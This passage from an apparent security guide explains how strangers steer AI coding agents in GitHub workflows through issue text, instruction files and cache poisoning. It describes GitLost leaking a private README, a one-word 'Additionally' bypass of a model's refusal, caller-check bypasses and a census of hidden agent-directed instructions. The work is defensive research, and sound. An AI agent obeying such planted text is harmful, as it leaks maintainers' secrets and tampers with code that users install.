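Daelman's remarks on other agents are directly relevant to the example repository. He says a stranger can almost always get a Claude Code workflow to leak a privileged workflow token if accounts without write access can start the workflow. In Aikido's tests this worked even when the workflow kept the issue's text out of the prompt and the agent fetched it with its tools. He gives no figures. He also warns about GitHub's AI Inference action, the plain model call used in the summary template. An optional setting connects it to GitHub through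 a tool server, and a stranger who steers the model can then use the server's tools with the maintainer's token. If someone turns that setting on, an inventory that lists the action as having "no tools" needs to be updated.

### GitLost and access to other repositories

An agent that can read private files and post in public can be made to publish those files, even if it can't edit code. Sasi Levi of Noma, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated this in *GitLost* in July 2026 with an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. The workflow started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied in a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

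Noma posed as a sales executive who had just met a customer and opened an issue in a public repository. Noma used the issue to ask for the contents of README files, including one in a private repository. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the private README and a public one and posted both in a comment that anyone could read. Noma also asked about a third repository, but that one had no README, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

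The model's judgement offered some protection, but adding one word was enough to bypass it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot refused the instruction when it stood alone but complied when it began with "Additionally". Noma's explanation is that the word made the instruction look like a continuation of the existing task.

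GitLost, which Levi calls a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, depends on access that the feature doesn't grant by default. The feature's tools can normally read the current repository and public ones, but GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* says that a maintainer has to add a personal access token or a GitHub App before the tools can read other private repositories. Noma, which ran the demonstration on its own repositories, had granted the access needed to read the private file. Organisations have ordinary reasons to let an agent read several repositories at once, so the setup is plausible.

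GitHub also designed the feature so that separate jobs perform an agent's writes, and only the kinds the workflow permits. This didn't help, because the workflow permitted comments and the agent put the stolen text in a comment.

It is unclear how GitHub responded. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported soon after the disclosure that GitHub hadn't added one. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a later newsletter by the software vendor kiteworks, says that GitHub updated its documentation afterwards.

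An inventory should compare what a job can read with where it can write. If a job can read a private file and post comments that strangers can read, the reviewer should record that file as one strangers could obtain.

### Cline and the shared cache

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a triage workflow much like the one in the example. It ran Claude Code with access to a shell, and the same asterisk let any account start it. The maintainers restricted the workflow token more tightly than in the example, so it could read but not change code, and could write to issues. The job's only other credential was the model API key.

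The security researcher Adnan Khan found a way to reach Cline's releases from that job, which he describes in *Clinejection* (2026). In his attack, a stranger opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper package. The package appears to come from Cline's own repository but is in a fork. During installation, it runs a script containing the stranger's code on the triage job's runner, before the model can inspect it.

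The stranger could next target the cache. Any workflow could use it, even one whose file didn't mention caching, and all workflows on the default branch shared the same part of it. Cline's nightly release workflow also ran on that branch and restored its dependencies from the cache. The triage job couldn't overwrite those saved files because GitHub doesn't allow changes to a cache entry, and its token couldn't delete them. But the job could fill the cache with junk, which would cause GitHub to delete the least recently used entries. The stranger's code could then save malicious files under the names the release workflow looked for. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the release workflow would restore those files and run them on a runner that also held Cline's publishing credentials.

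Cline used separate secrets for nightly and production releases, but any of the nightly credentials could publish a production release. The two marketplaces for its editor extension issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension, and on npm both kinds of release used the same package. Cline also required a maintainer's approval for its production release workflow, but someone with the credentials could publish without running it.

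| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | GitHub begins deleting old cache entries as soon as a repository's cache passes 10 GB, instead of once a day. This makes the attack possible within a single run. |
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow. |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times, by email and direct message. He receives only a ticket number. |
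| 31 January to 3 February | Several of Cline's nightly release runs fail in an unusual way. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing its credentials. |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan forwards the message to Cline. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials and revoked the old ones. |
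| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, 2.3.0, with an npm token that still works. |
| 17 February, from 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the token. |
| 24 February | Cline publishes a post-mortem. |

### What the evidence on Cline supports

Khan demonstrated the first part of the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, with debug logging turned on and his own API key. The agent ran the planted script in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many there were. He worked out the rest from Cline's workflow files and from earlier research in which he had used the same cache technique. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes a statement he added after the unauthorized package appeared, saying that he had not conducted overt tests on Cline's own repository.

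In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) agrees with Khan about the token's permissions, the shared cache and the path from there to the publishing credentials. He also confirms that a third party published version 2.3.0 with an exposed npm token that Cline had failed to revoke. But he describes the path through the cache as one an attacker could take, and provides no logs showing that the third party took it.

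Nobody has publicly established who stole the token or exactly how, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out. The best evidence is the series of failures around the start of February. The nightly workflow restored a cache that seemed to lack the expected dependencies, and then a routine clean-up step failed without printing anything. Khan recognized this as a trace of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had published, which suggests that someone had tampered with the cache before he disclosed the flaw. The failures don't show how they got their code onto a runner, and Khan says only that the triage workflow is the most obvious route.

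The Hacker News (2026) presents Khan's chain as what happened, although it also says the culprit is unknown. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* says that another person found Khan's proof of concept in his test repository and used it against Cline. Both accounts fit the known facts, but Cline's post-mortem doesn't confirm either. Cline says the route was open for seven weeks, so a reviewer can treat it as real without treating the theft as solved.

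### How Cline handled the credentials

The unauthorized package did little damage. It was the previous version with one added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the package. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. The same method could have delivered a program that steals credentials.

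Cline could have prevented it, but when its staff replaced the npm credentials after Khan's disclosure, they deleted the wrong token. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation and saw no active tokens, but the page didn't show the leaked one. The anonymous email of 10 February was a further warning that some credentials still worked. Cline replied that its rotation was complete, and later told Khan that it should have looked into his warning more carefully.

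Plate (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, says that Cline had already set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from an approved workflow without a stored token. The attacker apparently got around it by using an old, long-lived token that still worked. An inventory should therefore list every credential that the issuing service still accepts, even those that no workflow uses any more.

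Cline now publishes to npm only from its workflow, without long-lived tokens, and no longer uses the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. When it replaces a credential, it tests whether the old one has stopped working. It has removed its AI triage workflows and says any future ones will be read-only and have no shell. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

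### The example repository's inventory

The table lists what the example's `triage` job can reach, from most to least harmful. Harm to people who install the project's software comes before harm to the maintainer, and lasting damage comes before damage that ends with the job.

| Rank | Authority | Worst likely result | Does triage need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `contents: write` on the workflow token | A stranger changes the code that users install, on any branch without protection rules | No |
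| 2 | Shell with open network access | A stranger runs any program on the runner and sends out every credential it can find | No |
| 3 | Model API key | A stranger spends the maintainer's money until someone revokes the key | Yes, to call the model |
| 4 | `pull-requests: write` | A stranger closes or rewrites other people's pull requests or, with `contents: write`, merges one | No |
| 5 | `issues: write` | A stranger edits or closes anyone's issues, or publishes stolen data in a comment | Yes, but only for the new issue |
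| 6 | Token left on the runner by `actions/checkout` | Nothing more than the workflow token already allows | No |
| 7 | Shared cache | Little at present, because no other workflow restores files from it | No |
| 8 | Other repositories | A stranger reads public repositories, as anyone can | No |

`contents: write` comes first because a commit outlasts the token and stays until someone notices it. No job in the example's file uses the agent's answer, so there is no Prompt-to-Script route through a job output. But if the agent changes a build script on `main`, the next workflow that runs the script will carry out the stranger's instructions with that workflow's credentials. Pushing with the workflow token won't start that workflow, but the maintainer's next push might.

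The shell ranks second because the runner holds only two credentials, and the worse one already has its own row. The shell could arguably rank first, because it makes most of the other entries easier to misuse, and the order would change in a job with a cloud password or a publishing token. The API key ranks above the remaining permissions because it keeps working after the job ends. The job also needs access to the key in some form, whereas the maintainer could remove most of the other entries without affecting triage.

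`actions/checkout` leaves behind a copy of a token that the agent already has, so the copy is easy to overlook. A maintainer who stopped passing the token to the agent might assume that it was gone from the job, but the copy would still be there.

The agent in the `summon` job can do the same things, but more of them serve a purpose there because the maintainer wants it to write code and open pull requests. They are no less harmful if a stranger's comment steers the agent.

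The job in the example is easier to exploit than Cline's triage job. A stranger who steered Cline's agent had to go through the cache, wait for the nightly release and steal a credential before reaching users. The agent in the example can push to the repository directly.

The cache ranks low only because of what the repository currently contains. It could rank first if the maintainer added a release workflow that held a publishing token and restored its dependencies from the cache. GitHub's 2026 restriction on cache writes blocks that route for the events it covers, so the maintainer would need to check that it covers the events that start `triage` and `summon`. They would also have to redo the inventory for both jobs, even though neither had changed.

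## Restricting who can start the agent

The example's `triage` job is dangerous largely because anyone can start it by opening an issue. A **caller check** tests the identity or role of the triggering account before the agent starts. Some actions have one built in, and a maintainer can also add one to the workflow as an `if` condition on the job. GitHub evaluates the `if` condition before the job reaches a runner, while a built-in check runs only when the job gets to the action's step. TinyUSB, an open-source USB library, uses both. Its workflow tests the issue author's association with the repository before starting a Claude job that can write to the code.

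### Five kinds of caller check

| Check | What it proves | What it costs a public project | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, looked up through GitHub's API | The account can already push changes | Strangers, and helpers with only the triage role, can't start the agent | The code may skip the lookup for bots |
| `author_association` | The author of one piece of text has some tie to the repository | Little, since the value is already in the event record | It admits people without write access |
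| Named allowlist | The recorded account has an approved name | Someone has to keep the list current | An attacker may register the name, or get its owner to act |
| A maintainer's label | An account with at least the triage role, or a bot, added the label | Someone has to look at every issue | The issue may contain hidden text, or its author may edit it afterwards |
| Manual approval of a run | Someone with write access let the run go ahead | Each run waits for a person | GitHub's approval setting covers only pull requests from forks, and not under every event |

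Checking for write access is the strongest of these restrictions because it uses the account's current role in this repository. An account that passes the check could usually change the code without the agent, so starting the agent adds little to what it can do.

Workflow authors often use `author_association` as a substitute for checking write access, and overestimate how much it restricts. A comment in OpenWrt's *Claude Code Review* workflow describes the permitted callers as users with write access, but the condition below it accepts any `OWNER`, `MEMBER` or `COLLABORATOR`. A collaborator may have only the triage role, which doesn't include write access. OpenWrt gave that job read-only access to the code, so the looser check can do less harm there.

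Flutter, an open-source toolkit for building apps, combines the same test with several others in *Gemini Dispatch*. It accepts a comment command only if the comment begins with `@gemini-cli`, comes from a user account rather than an app, and its author has one of those three associations. It automatically reviews new pull requests only if they come from the repository's own branches, which an outsider can't push to. It also refuses any run whose actor is Dependabot.

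Requiring a label before the agent starts adds a person's judgement, but only about what that person saw. OpenAI's *Security* warns that a maintainer who labels an outsider's issue still passes untrusted input to the agent, and that HTML comments can hide part of it. A label is even weaker evidence of review if an automation adds it. In the GitLost demonstration, an automation assigned the issue that started the agent, so nobody at the project had to read it first.

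Content can also change between the decision to start the agent and the run itself. Khan says this weakness is also common in runs that a maintainer starts by hand through `workflow_dispatch`. When a maintainer approves a pull request, the job therefore needs to use the exact commit they reviewed.

GitHub's approval setting holds `pull_request` runs from forks until someone approves them. Projects can require approval only for first-time contributors, but Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* points out that an attacker can earn trust with a harmless typo fix, then send hostile changes. For public projects that run jobs on their own machines, OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends reviewing and approving every run from an outside contributor.

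The setting doesn't help with issues, comments or `pull_request_target`, the events that give an agent access to secrets. For those, a maintainer can assign the job to an environment, a group of deployment settings that can require a reviewer's approval before the job starts. On the `triage` job, that would mean one approval click per issue.

### What the common actions check by default

Of the 1,033 AI actions that Wang and colleagues analysed, only 21 gave workflow authors an explicit setting to control who could start them. The researchers counted settings in each action's published metadata, so the 21 doesn't reflect any checks that maintainers wrote into their own workflows. The 1,033 also includes 301 actions that turned out not to use a language model. A model classified the actions, and its labels matched the researchers' on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 actions.

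Among the ten most-used actions in the study, only Anthropic's `claude-code-action` and OpenAI's `codex-action` had settings that restrict who can start the agent. Workflows are better protected than that count suggests, because `claude-code-action` was the most popular action, appearing in 5,212 of the 13,392 workflows.

| Action | People without write access | Bots and apps | Settings that relax the check |
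|---|---|---|---|
| `claude-code-action` (Anthropic) | Refused | Refused | `allowed_non_write_users`, `allowed_bots` |
| `claude-code-base-action` (Anthropic) | Accepted | Accepted | No check to relax |
| `codex-action` (OpenAI) | Refused | Need write access, like people | `allow-users`, `allow-bots`, `allow-bot-users` |
| `run-gemini-cli` (Google) | Accepted | Accepted | No check to relax |
| `ai-inference` (GitHub) | Accepted | Accepted | No check to relax |

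The two Anthropic actions are easy to confuse because both names start with "claude-code", so a reviewer has to read the full name to tell which one a workflow uses. Anthropic's *Security* describes the base action as a lower-level building block without permission checks. Wang and colleagues found the base action in 227 workflows.

Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* lets workflow authors decide who can start the agent. It recommends that a maintainer start pull request reviews deliberately, and not on forks. It also tells authors to set `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` to true, after hardening the workflow if it handles any untrusted data. A reviewer can't tell from this value who can start the agent.

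GitHub leaves caller checks for `ai-inference` to the workflow, but strangers can't start its Copilot coding agent directly, because they can't assign issues.

A project that wants an agent to triage strangers' issues has to loosen the default restriction on who can start it. OpenAI's issue labeller set `allow-users` to an asterisk, and Anthropic's example triage workflow did the same with `allowed_non_write_users`. OpenAI warns that an open setting also lets people use the project's API quota for unrelated work. In February 2026 Anthropic merged *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026), which detects when a pull request adds or changes `allowed_non_write_users` and posts a comment asking for a security review. Other projects could easily copy this workflow.

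### When any app could pass the check

`claude-code-action` has two modes. In agent mode it carries out a `prompt` from the workflow file, as in the example's `triage` job. In tag mode it waits for someone to mention it, as in `summon`. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported that any GitHub App could start agent mode, even one with no rights in the repository.

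The action's permission function was supposed to look up the triggering account's role, but it approved without a lookup any account whose name ended in "[bot]", the suffix for GitHub Apps. This was unsafe because an app can open issues and pull requests on a public repository without an administrator installing it there. An attacker could register an app, install it on their own repository and use its token to open an issue in the target repository. Tag mode also checked that the actor was a human user, but agent mode did not.

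The attack needed a public repository with an agent-mode workflow that ran on an event that an outside app could trigger. The maintainer didn't have to relax any setting. The attacker still had to steer the agent, and what the attacker could do through it depended on what the job was authorized to do.

In RyotaK's main scenario, the job also had `id-token: write`, a permission that lets a job prove its identity to outside services. The steered agent disclosed the credentials used for that proof, which the attacker could exchange with Anthropic's server for a token that allowed changes to the repository's code and workflows. RyotaK used the flaw to create a test commit. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it.

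RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by applying the human-user test in agent mode too. Anthropic rated the reported vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for later bypasses. RyotaK lists 1.0.94 as the version with the fixes.

Anthropic's *Security* (2025) had already stated in November that bots couldn't trigger the action by default. In agent mode they could, so anyone who reviewed an agent-mode workflow from the documentation alone would have wrongly concluded that bots were blocked. A Linux kernel testing project discovered the discrepancy when Anthropic's *fix* broke its AI code reviews. Its maintainers had unknowingly relied on the flaw and had to add their bots to `allowed_bots`.

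Wiz found the same suffix test in `codex-action`, where it took effect if the maintainer turned on `allow-bots`. For `claude-code-action`, Wiz describes a bypass that requires `allowed_bots` to be set to `*`. This flaw is narrower than the one RyotaK reported and is consistent with how the action has worked since January.

Listing one app by name is safer, but Wiz found that the actions compared only the name. If nobody held the listed name on GitHub, an attacker could register an app under it and pass the check. Wiz calls these "Dangling GitHub Apps", by analogy with web domains that someone else can claim. Before adding an app to a list, a maintainer should check that it exists and who owns it.

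OpenAI responded by restricting the `allow-bots` setting in its *Codex GitHub Action*. In the October 2025 version, the setting let any GitHub App or bot skip the write-access check. The current version limits it to `github-actions[bot]`, and maintainers have to name any other bot in `allow-bot-users`, which doesn't accept wildcards. Wiz says OpenAI also removed Dependabot from the accounts it treated as trusted.

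Anthropic responded to Wiz by changing its documentation but kept the wildcard. It now warns that an allowed bot doesn't need write access to the repository or to be installed on it, and recommends listing allowed bots explicitly. If a workflow has the asterisk in `allowed_bots`, any outside app that can trigger the workflow's events can therefore still start the agent.

### How a stranger borrows Dependabot's name

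A check can also fail when the app is genuine and its name is correct. Many projects let Dependabot start privileged workflows because approving each of its updates by hand is tedious. Vincent (2024), in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, shows how an outsider could abuse that trust, with real examples from Spring Security and tRPC. BoostSecurity Labs' *Weaponizing Dependabot* explains the technique step by step, using a workflow that automatically merges a pull request if `github.actor` is Dependabot.

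1. The stranger forks the project and puts hostile code on the fork's default branch.
2. The stranger enables Dependabot on the fork, where it creates a branch to update an old dependency. Dependabot starts from the default branch, so its branch contains the hostile code.
3. The stranger opens a pull request from that branch to the original project. The workflow starts there, but the actor is the stranger, so the check stops the merge.
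4. Back in the fork, the stranger posts a comment telling Dependabot to rebuild its branch. Dependabot obeys, because the stranger owns the fork.
5. Dependabot pushes the rebuilt branch, which updates the pull request in the original project. GitHub records Dependabot as the actor for that update, so the check passes and the workflow merges the stranger's code.

This is a confused deputy inside the check. Maintainers gave Dependabot's name a power that strangers lack, much as Tymshare gave its compiler a licence. Without claiming to be Dependabot, a stranger can make a request they are entitled to make in their own repository, and Dependabot's response makes it the actor in someone else's. `github.actor` correctly identifies Dependabot, which pushed the update, but the workflow's author has mistaken it for the person behind the pull request.

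This pattern doesn't require an AI agent. Attackers used it against Kong's Ingress Controller in December 2024, according to BoostSecurity Labs. Wiz applied it to agents after finding several popular projects that had allowlisted Dependabot in `claude-code-action`. In Wiz's test, the action refused a run triggered by an ordinary user, then accepted one after Dependabot became the actor.

Wiz says that another Dependabot command lets an outsider trigger `issue_comment` workflows under Dependabot's name, but BoostSecurity Labs says an outsider can't do this from a fork. A maintainer who isn't sure is safer assuming that Wiz is right, since leaving Dependabot off an agent's allowlist has few drawbacks.

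Checking a different identity field may not help. When a change to a pull request triggers a `pull_request_target` workflow, BoostSecurity Labs considers `github.actor`, `github.triggering_actor`, the event's sender and the numeric account IDs unreliable. When other pull request activity triggers the workflow, it considers the pull request's author safer to check. Its free scanner, poutine, has a rule for automatic merges that depend on the wrong identity field.

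GitHub removed several Dependabot comment commands in January 2026, including the merge command, but the rebuild command still works. Other bots could have the same confused-deputy problem if strangers can direct them and maintainers trust them.

### A perfect check on the example repository

If the maintainer deletes the `allowed_non_write_users` line from `triage`, strangers' issues no longer start the agent, but those are the issues the maintainer wanted it to sort. The maintainer could instead have the job start when someone adds a label. The action would then check the account that added the label, so a helper with only the triage role couldn't start it either. RyotaK, who reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's own restrictions on commands, recommends avoiding the open setting even in jobs with few permissions.

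The `summon` job already rejects requests from strangers. Even a perfect check, one that no bot or impersonator could pass, would not help in the case of the stranger's crash report, because the maintainer really did ask for the fix. The agent would still read the stranger's instructions while holding a token that can write to the code.

The check still has value because the stranger can't choose when the agent runs, use the API key at will or keep trying new wording until something works. Each attempt has to wait for a maintainer, who may notice that something is wrong.

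Someone the check has refused may still be able to add text after a maintainer authorizes a run. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how a collaborator with only the triage role could wait for a maintainer to start `claude-code-action`, then move the cut-off for the text the run would accept so that it included material added after the maintainer's decision.

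The `triage` job can also undermine the check on `summon`. RyotaK describes an attack on a pair of workflows much like these. A stranger manipulates the agent in the workflow anyone can trigger and obtains its token, which can edit anyone's issues. The attacker waits for a trusted user to mention Claude in an issue, then rewrites the issue before the second agent reads it. The token expires when the first agent's job ends, so the timing would be tight unless that agent made the edit itself.

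Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger, but it still reads those edited earlier. If a stranger tricked the `triage` agent into editing an issue that the maintainer had written, and the maintainer later invoked Claude on that issue, Claude would read the stranger's instructions under the maintainer's name. Checks on the caller and the issue's author would both pass. The maintainer would have to look at the issue's edit history to find the change.

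## Restricting what the agent reads

A caller check doesn't control what the agent reads, so the maintainer may also want to limit which text reaches the model. The options, roughly from weakest to strongest, are marking untrusted text, removing text that people can't see, filtering text by author, ignoring changes made after the trigger, and loading instruction files only from a trusted branch. The last two are reliable but narrow, so they don't replace an author filter.

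### Marking untrusted text

Marking leaves everything in the prompt but labels the part the model should treat as data. Nakibly and Babo used it in their own study when they had language models classify text that might be hostile. They put the text between delimiters and told the model never to follow instructions in it. They also removed imitation delimiters from the text, because an attacker could otherwise write the closing delimiter and make whatever followed look like the maintainer's part of the prompt.

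In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, a monitoring software company, recommend that the workflow save the untrusted text to a file and the prompt tell the model to read that file. This separates the untrusted text from the maintainer's instruction, but the model still reads that text. In Aikido's tests, agents leaked tokens even when the prompt left out the issue's text and the agents fetched it themselves.

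On a public repository, an attacker can also read the workflow and write text designed to get past the marks. In February 2026, an attacker told Datadog's triage agent to ignore the defensive instructions in its prompt and referred to one of them specifically.

### Stripping hidden text

According to the code that Wiz reproduces, `claude-code-action` removes HTML comments, invisible characters, image descriptions, link titles and hidden HTML attributes. GitHub describes a similar filter for Copilot's cloud agent, which stops HTML comments like Guan's from reaching the model.

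This brings what the agent reads closer to what the maintainer saw before invoking it. The match isn't exact, and Anthropic warns that people may find new ways to hide text. For example, an author can hide mathematical notation on GitHub by colouring it to match the page's background. None of the functions in Wiz's excerpt specifically targets this trick.

Stripping hidden text also doesn't remove visible instructions. Aikido wrote the instructions in its test issue to look like part of the project's guidance, and Noma worded its request for the private file like an ordinary business request.

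Maintainers also need to check how the text reaches the agent. In the example's `triage` job, GitHub inserts the issue's title and body into the prompt before the action starts. Anthropic describes its stripping as a protection for threads where someone tags Claude, so it may not cover this prompt. An agent with a shell can also fetch the issue's raw text from GitHub.

### Filtering by author

GitHub Agentic Workflows filters content by author, and does so by default on public repositories. GitHub calls this integrity filtering. It gives each item a level based mainly on the author's association with the repository and whether a maintainer has accepted the item.

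| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Text by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from the repository's own branches; trusted bots such as Dependabot |
| `unapproved` | Text by past contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Text by everyone else |

The workflow sets a minimum level, and a gateway between the agent and GitHub removes anything below it from GitHub's responses. The default minimum is `approved` on public repositories. Private repositories have no minimum unless someone sets one.

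GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains the choice to filter text by its author instead of its content. Attackers can get past a content filter by rewording hostile text or splitting it across several fields, but rewording doesn't change who wrote it. Making a content filter stricter also blocks more legitimate text.

The `approved` level relies on `author_association`, so it doesn't guarantee that an author has write access. It also can't detect when a trusted account is relaying someone else's text. Nakibly and Babo found a small Discord game whose bot files players' feature requests as GitHub issues, which the owner has a coding agent implement. One player's request contained a hidden instruction to award that player a million points and keep this secret during review. A filter that trusted the bot would have let the request through.

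A maintainer can raise a stranger's issue to `approved` by adding a chosen label or, with an optional feature, a thumbs-up. This suits the example's `summon` job, where the maintainer has usually read the crash report already. But under GitHub's published rules, the level depends on an issue's labels regardless of when its author last edited it, so a stranger could get an issue approved and then rewrite it.

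The filter is much less useful for `triage`. GitHub suggests `unapproved` for triaging a community's issues, but someone who has never contributed is ranked `none`, so that setting would drop many of the bug reports the maintainer wants sorted. Lowering the minimum to `none` lets in content from everyone except accounts the maintainer has blocked by name. GitHub advises maintainers who do this not to apply the agent's output without review.

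GitHub's documentation also leaves some doubt about what the filter covers. *Example* describes it as removing untrusted content before the run starts, whereas GitHub's reference page describes a check on tool results during the run. A maintainer who inserts an issue's body directly into the prompt should test whether the filter removes it. This is easy to check because the gateway logs each item it drops, with the author's name. The filter also doesn't stop leaks between repositories. GitHub tracks which data came from private repositories but doesn't yet prevent an agent from publishing it, as one did in GitLost.

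`claude-code-action` has a simpler filter, which is off by default. The `include_comments_by_actor` setting, described in Anthropic's *Usage*, lists the accounts whose comments Claude receives. An empty list includes everyone. The filter checks usernames, not roles, so someone has to remove a former maintainer's name by hand.

In the `summon` job, listing only the maintainer would remove a stranger's comment from a thread the maintainer opened. It probably wouldn't remove the crash report, because the report is the body of an issue and the setting covers comments. The agent could also use its shell to fetch the thread again without the filter.

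### Freezing the text at the trigger

According to commit notes in *Claude Code Action*, `claude-code-action` gets the time of each comment's last edit from GitHub and leaves out comments edited after the maintainer triggered it. It takes the title from the event record, so later changes to the title have no effect either.

The action drops an edited comment instead of using the earlier version. If the maintainer triggers Claude and then corrects a typo in an older comment, Claude may not receive that comment.

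The cut-off is only as reliable as the trigger time. When a label started a run, the action had to work out that time from GitHub's list of events on the issue, according to CodeAnt AI. If it picked a different event from the one the maintainer authorized, the cut-off moved. Jha found that a collaborator with the triage role could exploit this.

Freezing doesn't protect against text that was already there, such as instructions in the original crash report. It also doesn't cover linked web pages, which their owners can change at any time.

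### Loading instruction files from a trusted branch

An instruction file is an attractive target because the agent treats it as guidance from the project. Anthropic says Claude reads `CLAUDE.md` on every run. If the agent works on a pull request from a fork and loads this file from the fork's branch, whoever controls the fork can write part of the agent's standing instructions.

Configuration files can be worse, because some of them start programs. *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes such a flaw in `claude-code-action`. The action checked out the pull request's branch, read `.mcp.json` from it and started every tool server the file listed. A stranger could list their own program there and wait for a maintainer to invoke Claude on the pull request. The program would then run on the runner with access to the workflow's secrets. The caller check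 would pass because a maintainer had started the run, and the attack didn't depend on manipulating the model.

Version 1.0.74 fixed this by restoring `.mcp.json` and the `.claude/` directory from the base branch, the branch the pull request would merge into. Later versions of the action also restore `CLAUDE.md` files in subdirectories. Anthropic's lower-level `claude-code-base-action` doesn't restore anything.

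For `pull_request_target` and `workflow_run`, Anthropic recommends checking out the base branch and leaving it in place. If the agent needs an outside contributor's files, the workflow can put them in a subdirectory and give Claude access with `--add-dir`. The project's own configuration then stays at the top level, where Claude Code looks for it.

Trusted-branch loading is the strongest of these options because a stranger can't change the base branch without write access or a merge. It relies on nobody steering an agent that can write to that branch, such as the example's `triage` agent. A stranger who got that agent to edit `CLAUDE.md` on `main` would be writing instructions for every later run, including those the maintainer starts.

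### What still reaches the summon job

The table tracks seven kinds of text that a stranger could get the example's `summon` agent to read. It omits marking, which doesn't remove any text. The author filter has a minimum of `approved`.

| Stranger's text | Stripping hidden text | Author filter | Freezing at the trigger | Trusted-branch loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a crash report | Removes it | Removes it, along with the report | No effect | No effect |
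| Visible instruction in a crash report | No effect | Removes it, along with the report | No effect | No effect |
| Comment added after the summons | Removes any hidden part | Removes it | Removes it | No effect |
| Error log that the maintainer pasted into a comment | Removes any hidden part | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Instruction file changed in a fork's pull request | No effect | No effect | No effect | Uses the project's own version |
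| Instruction in the code under review | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Instruction on a linked web page | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The maintainer can keep the agent from reading linked pages by removing its web tools and network access. But an agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read that code, and a comment in it can contain an instruction as easily as an issue can.

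### How common hidden instructions are

Nakibly and Babo made the first large count of hidden text addressed to AI agents on GitHub. They collected 142.7 million items. About 95 million of these were all the public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. The other 47.6 million or so, which included comments, came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events that goes back further but covers only part of the site.

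They searched for concealment because keywords had worked badly. In a one-month trial with 3,721 suspicious phrases, 116 of the 123 matches they reviewed were false positives, often people discussing or testing prompt injection. The main study proceeded in these steps:

1. A program extracted HTML comments and discarded known machine-made ones, which left 4.9 million items with hidden text.
2. A fast language model flagged 34,448 of these as possibly addressed to an AI agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141.
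3. The researchers compared the hidden text with each repository's issue and pull request templates, which GitHub copies into new items. This removed 7,890 items whose authors hadn't written the hidden text.
4. People reviewed the remaining 5,251 items individually and confirmed 2,281 findings in 435 repositories.

The models had labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks. Human reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels and found 11 more attacks that the models had put in another category.

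| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| A project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | One agent claims a task so that others skip it |
| Someone steers what an AI writes | 374 | A team asks Copilot to review in Japanese |
| A project restricts agents | 345 | A template tells agents not to edit the section meant for people |
| Someone attacks another party's agent | 43 | An issue asks a triage agent to reveal its credentials |

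The 43 attacks are about one in 3.3 million items. Twenty-four were aimed at a particular kind of agent that the project ran, including 17 aimed at issue-triage agents. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the workflow first. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 were attempts to use the agent for an unrelated task, and eight were attempts to forge its verdict, for example by telling a triage agent to let an issue through. One account made 11 of the 16 attempts to use agents for unrelated tasks. It posted the same bait issue in its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on the issue to star all of those repositories.

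Blocking new accounts would have stopped few of these attacks. The attackers' accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack. Some attackers may have been security researchers, since six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers use to prove that an exploit works. The study counted these six attacks because those services can also receive real secrets.

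On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, some in closed issues. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read them.

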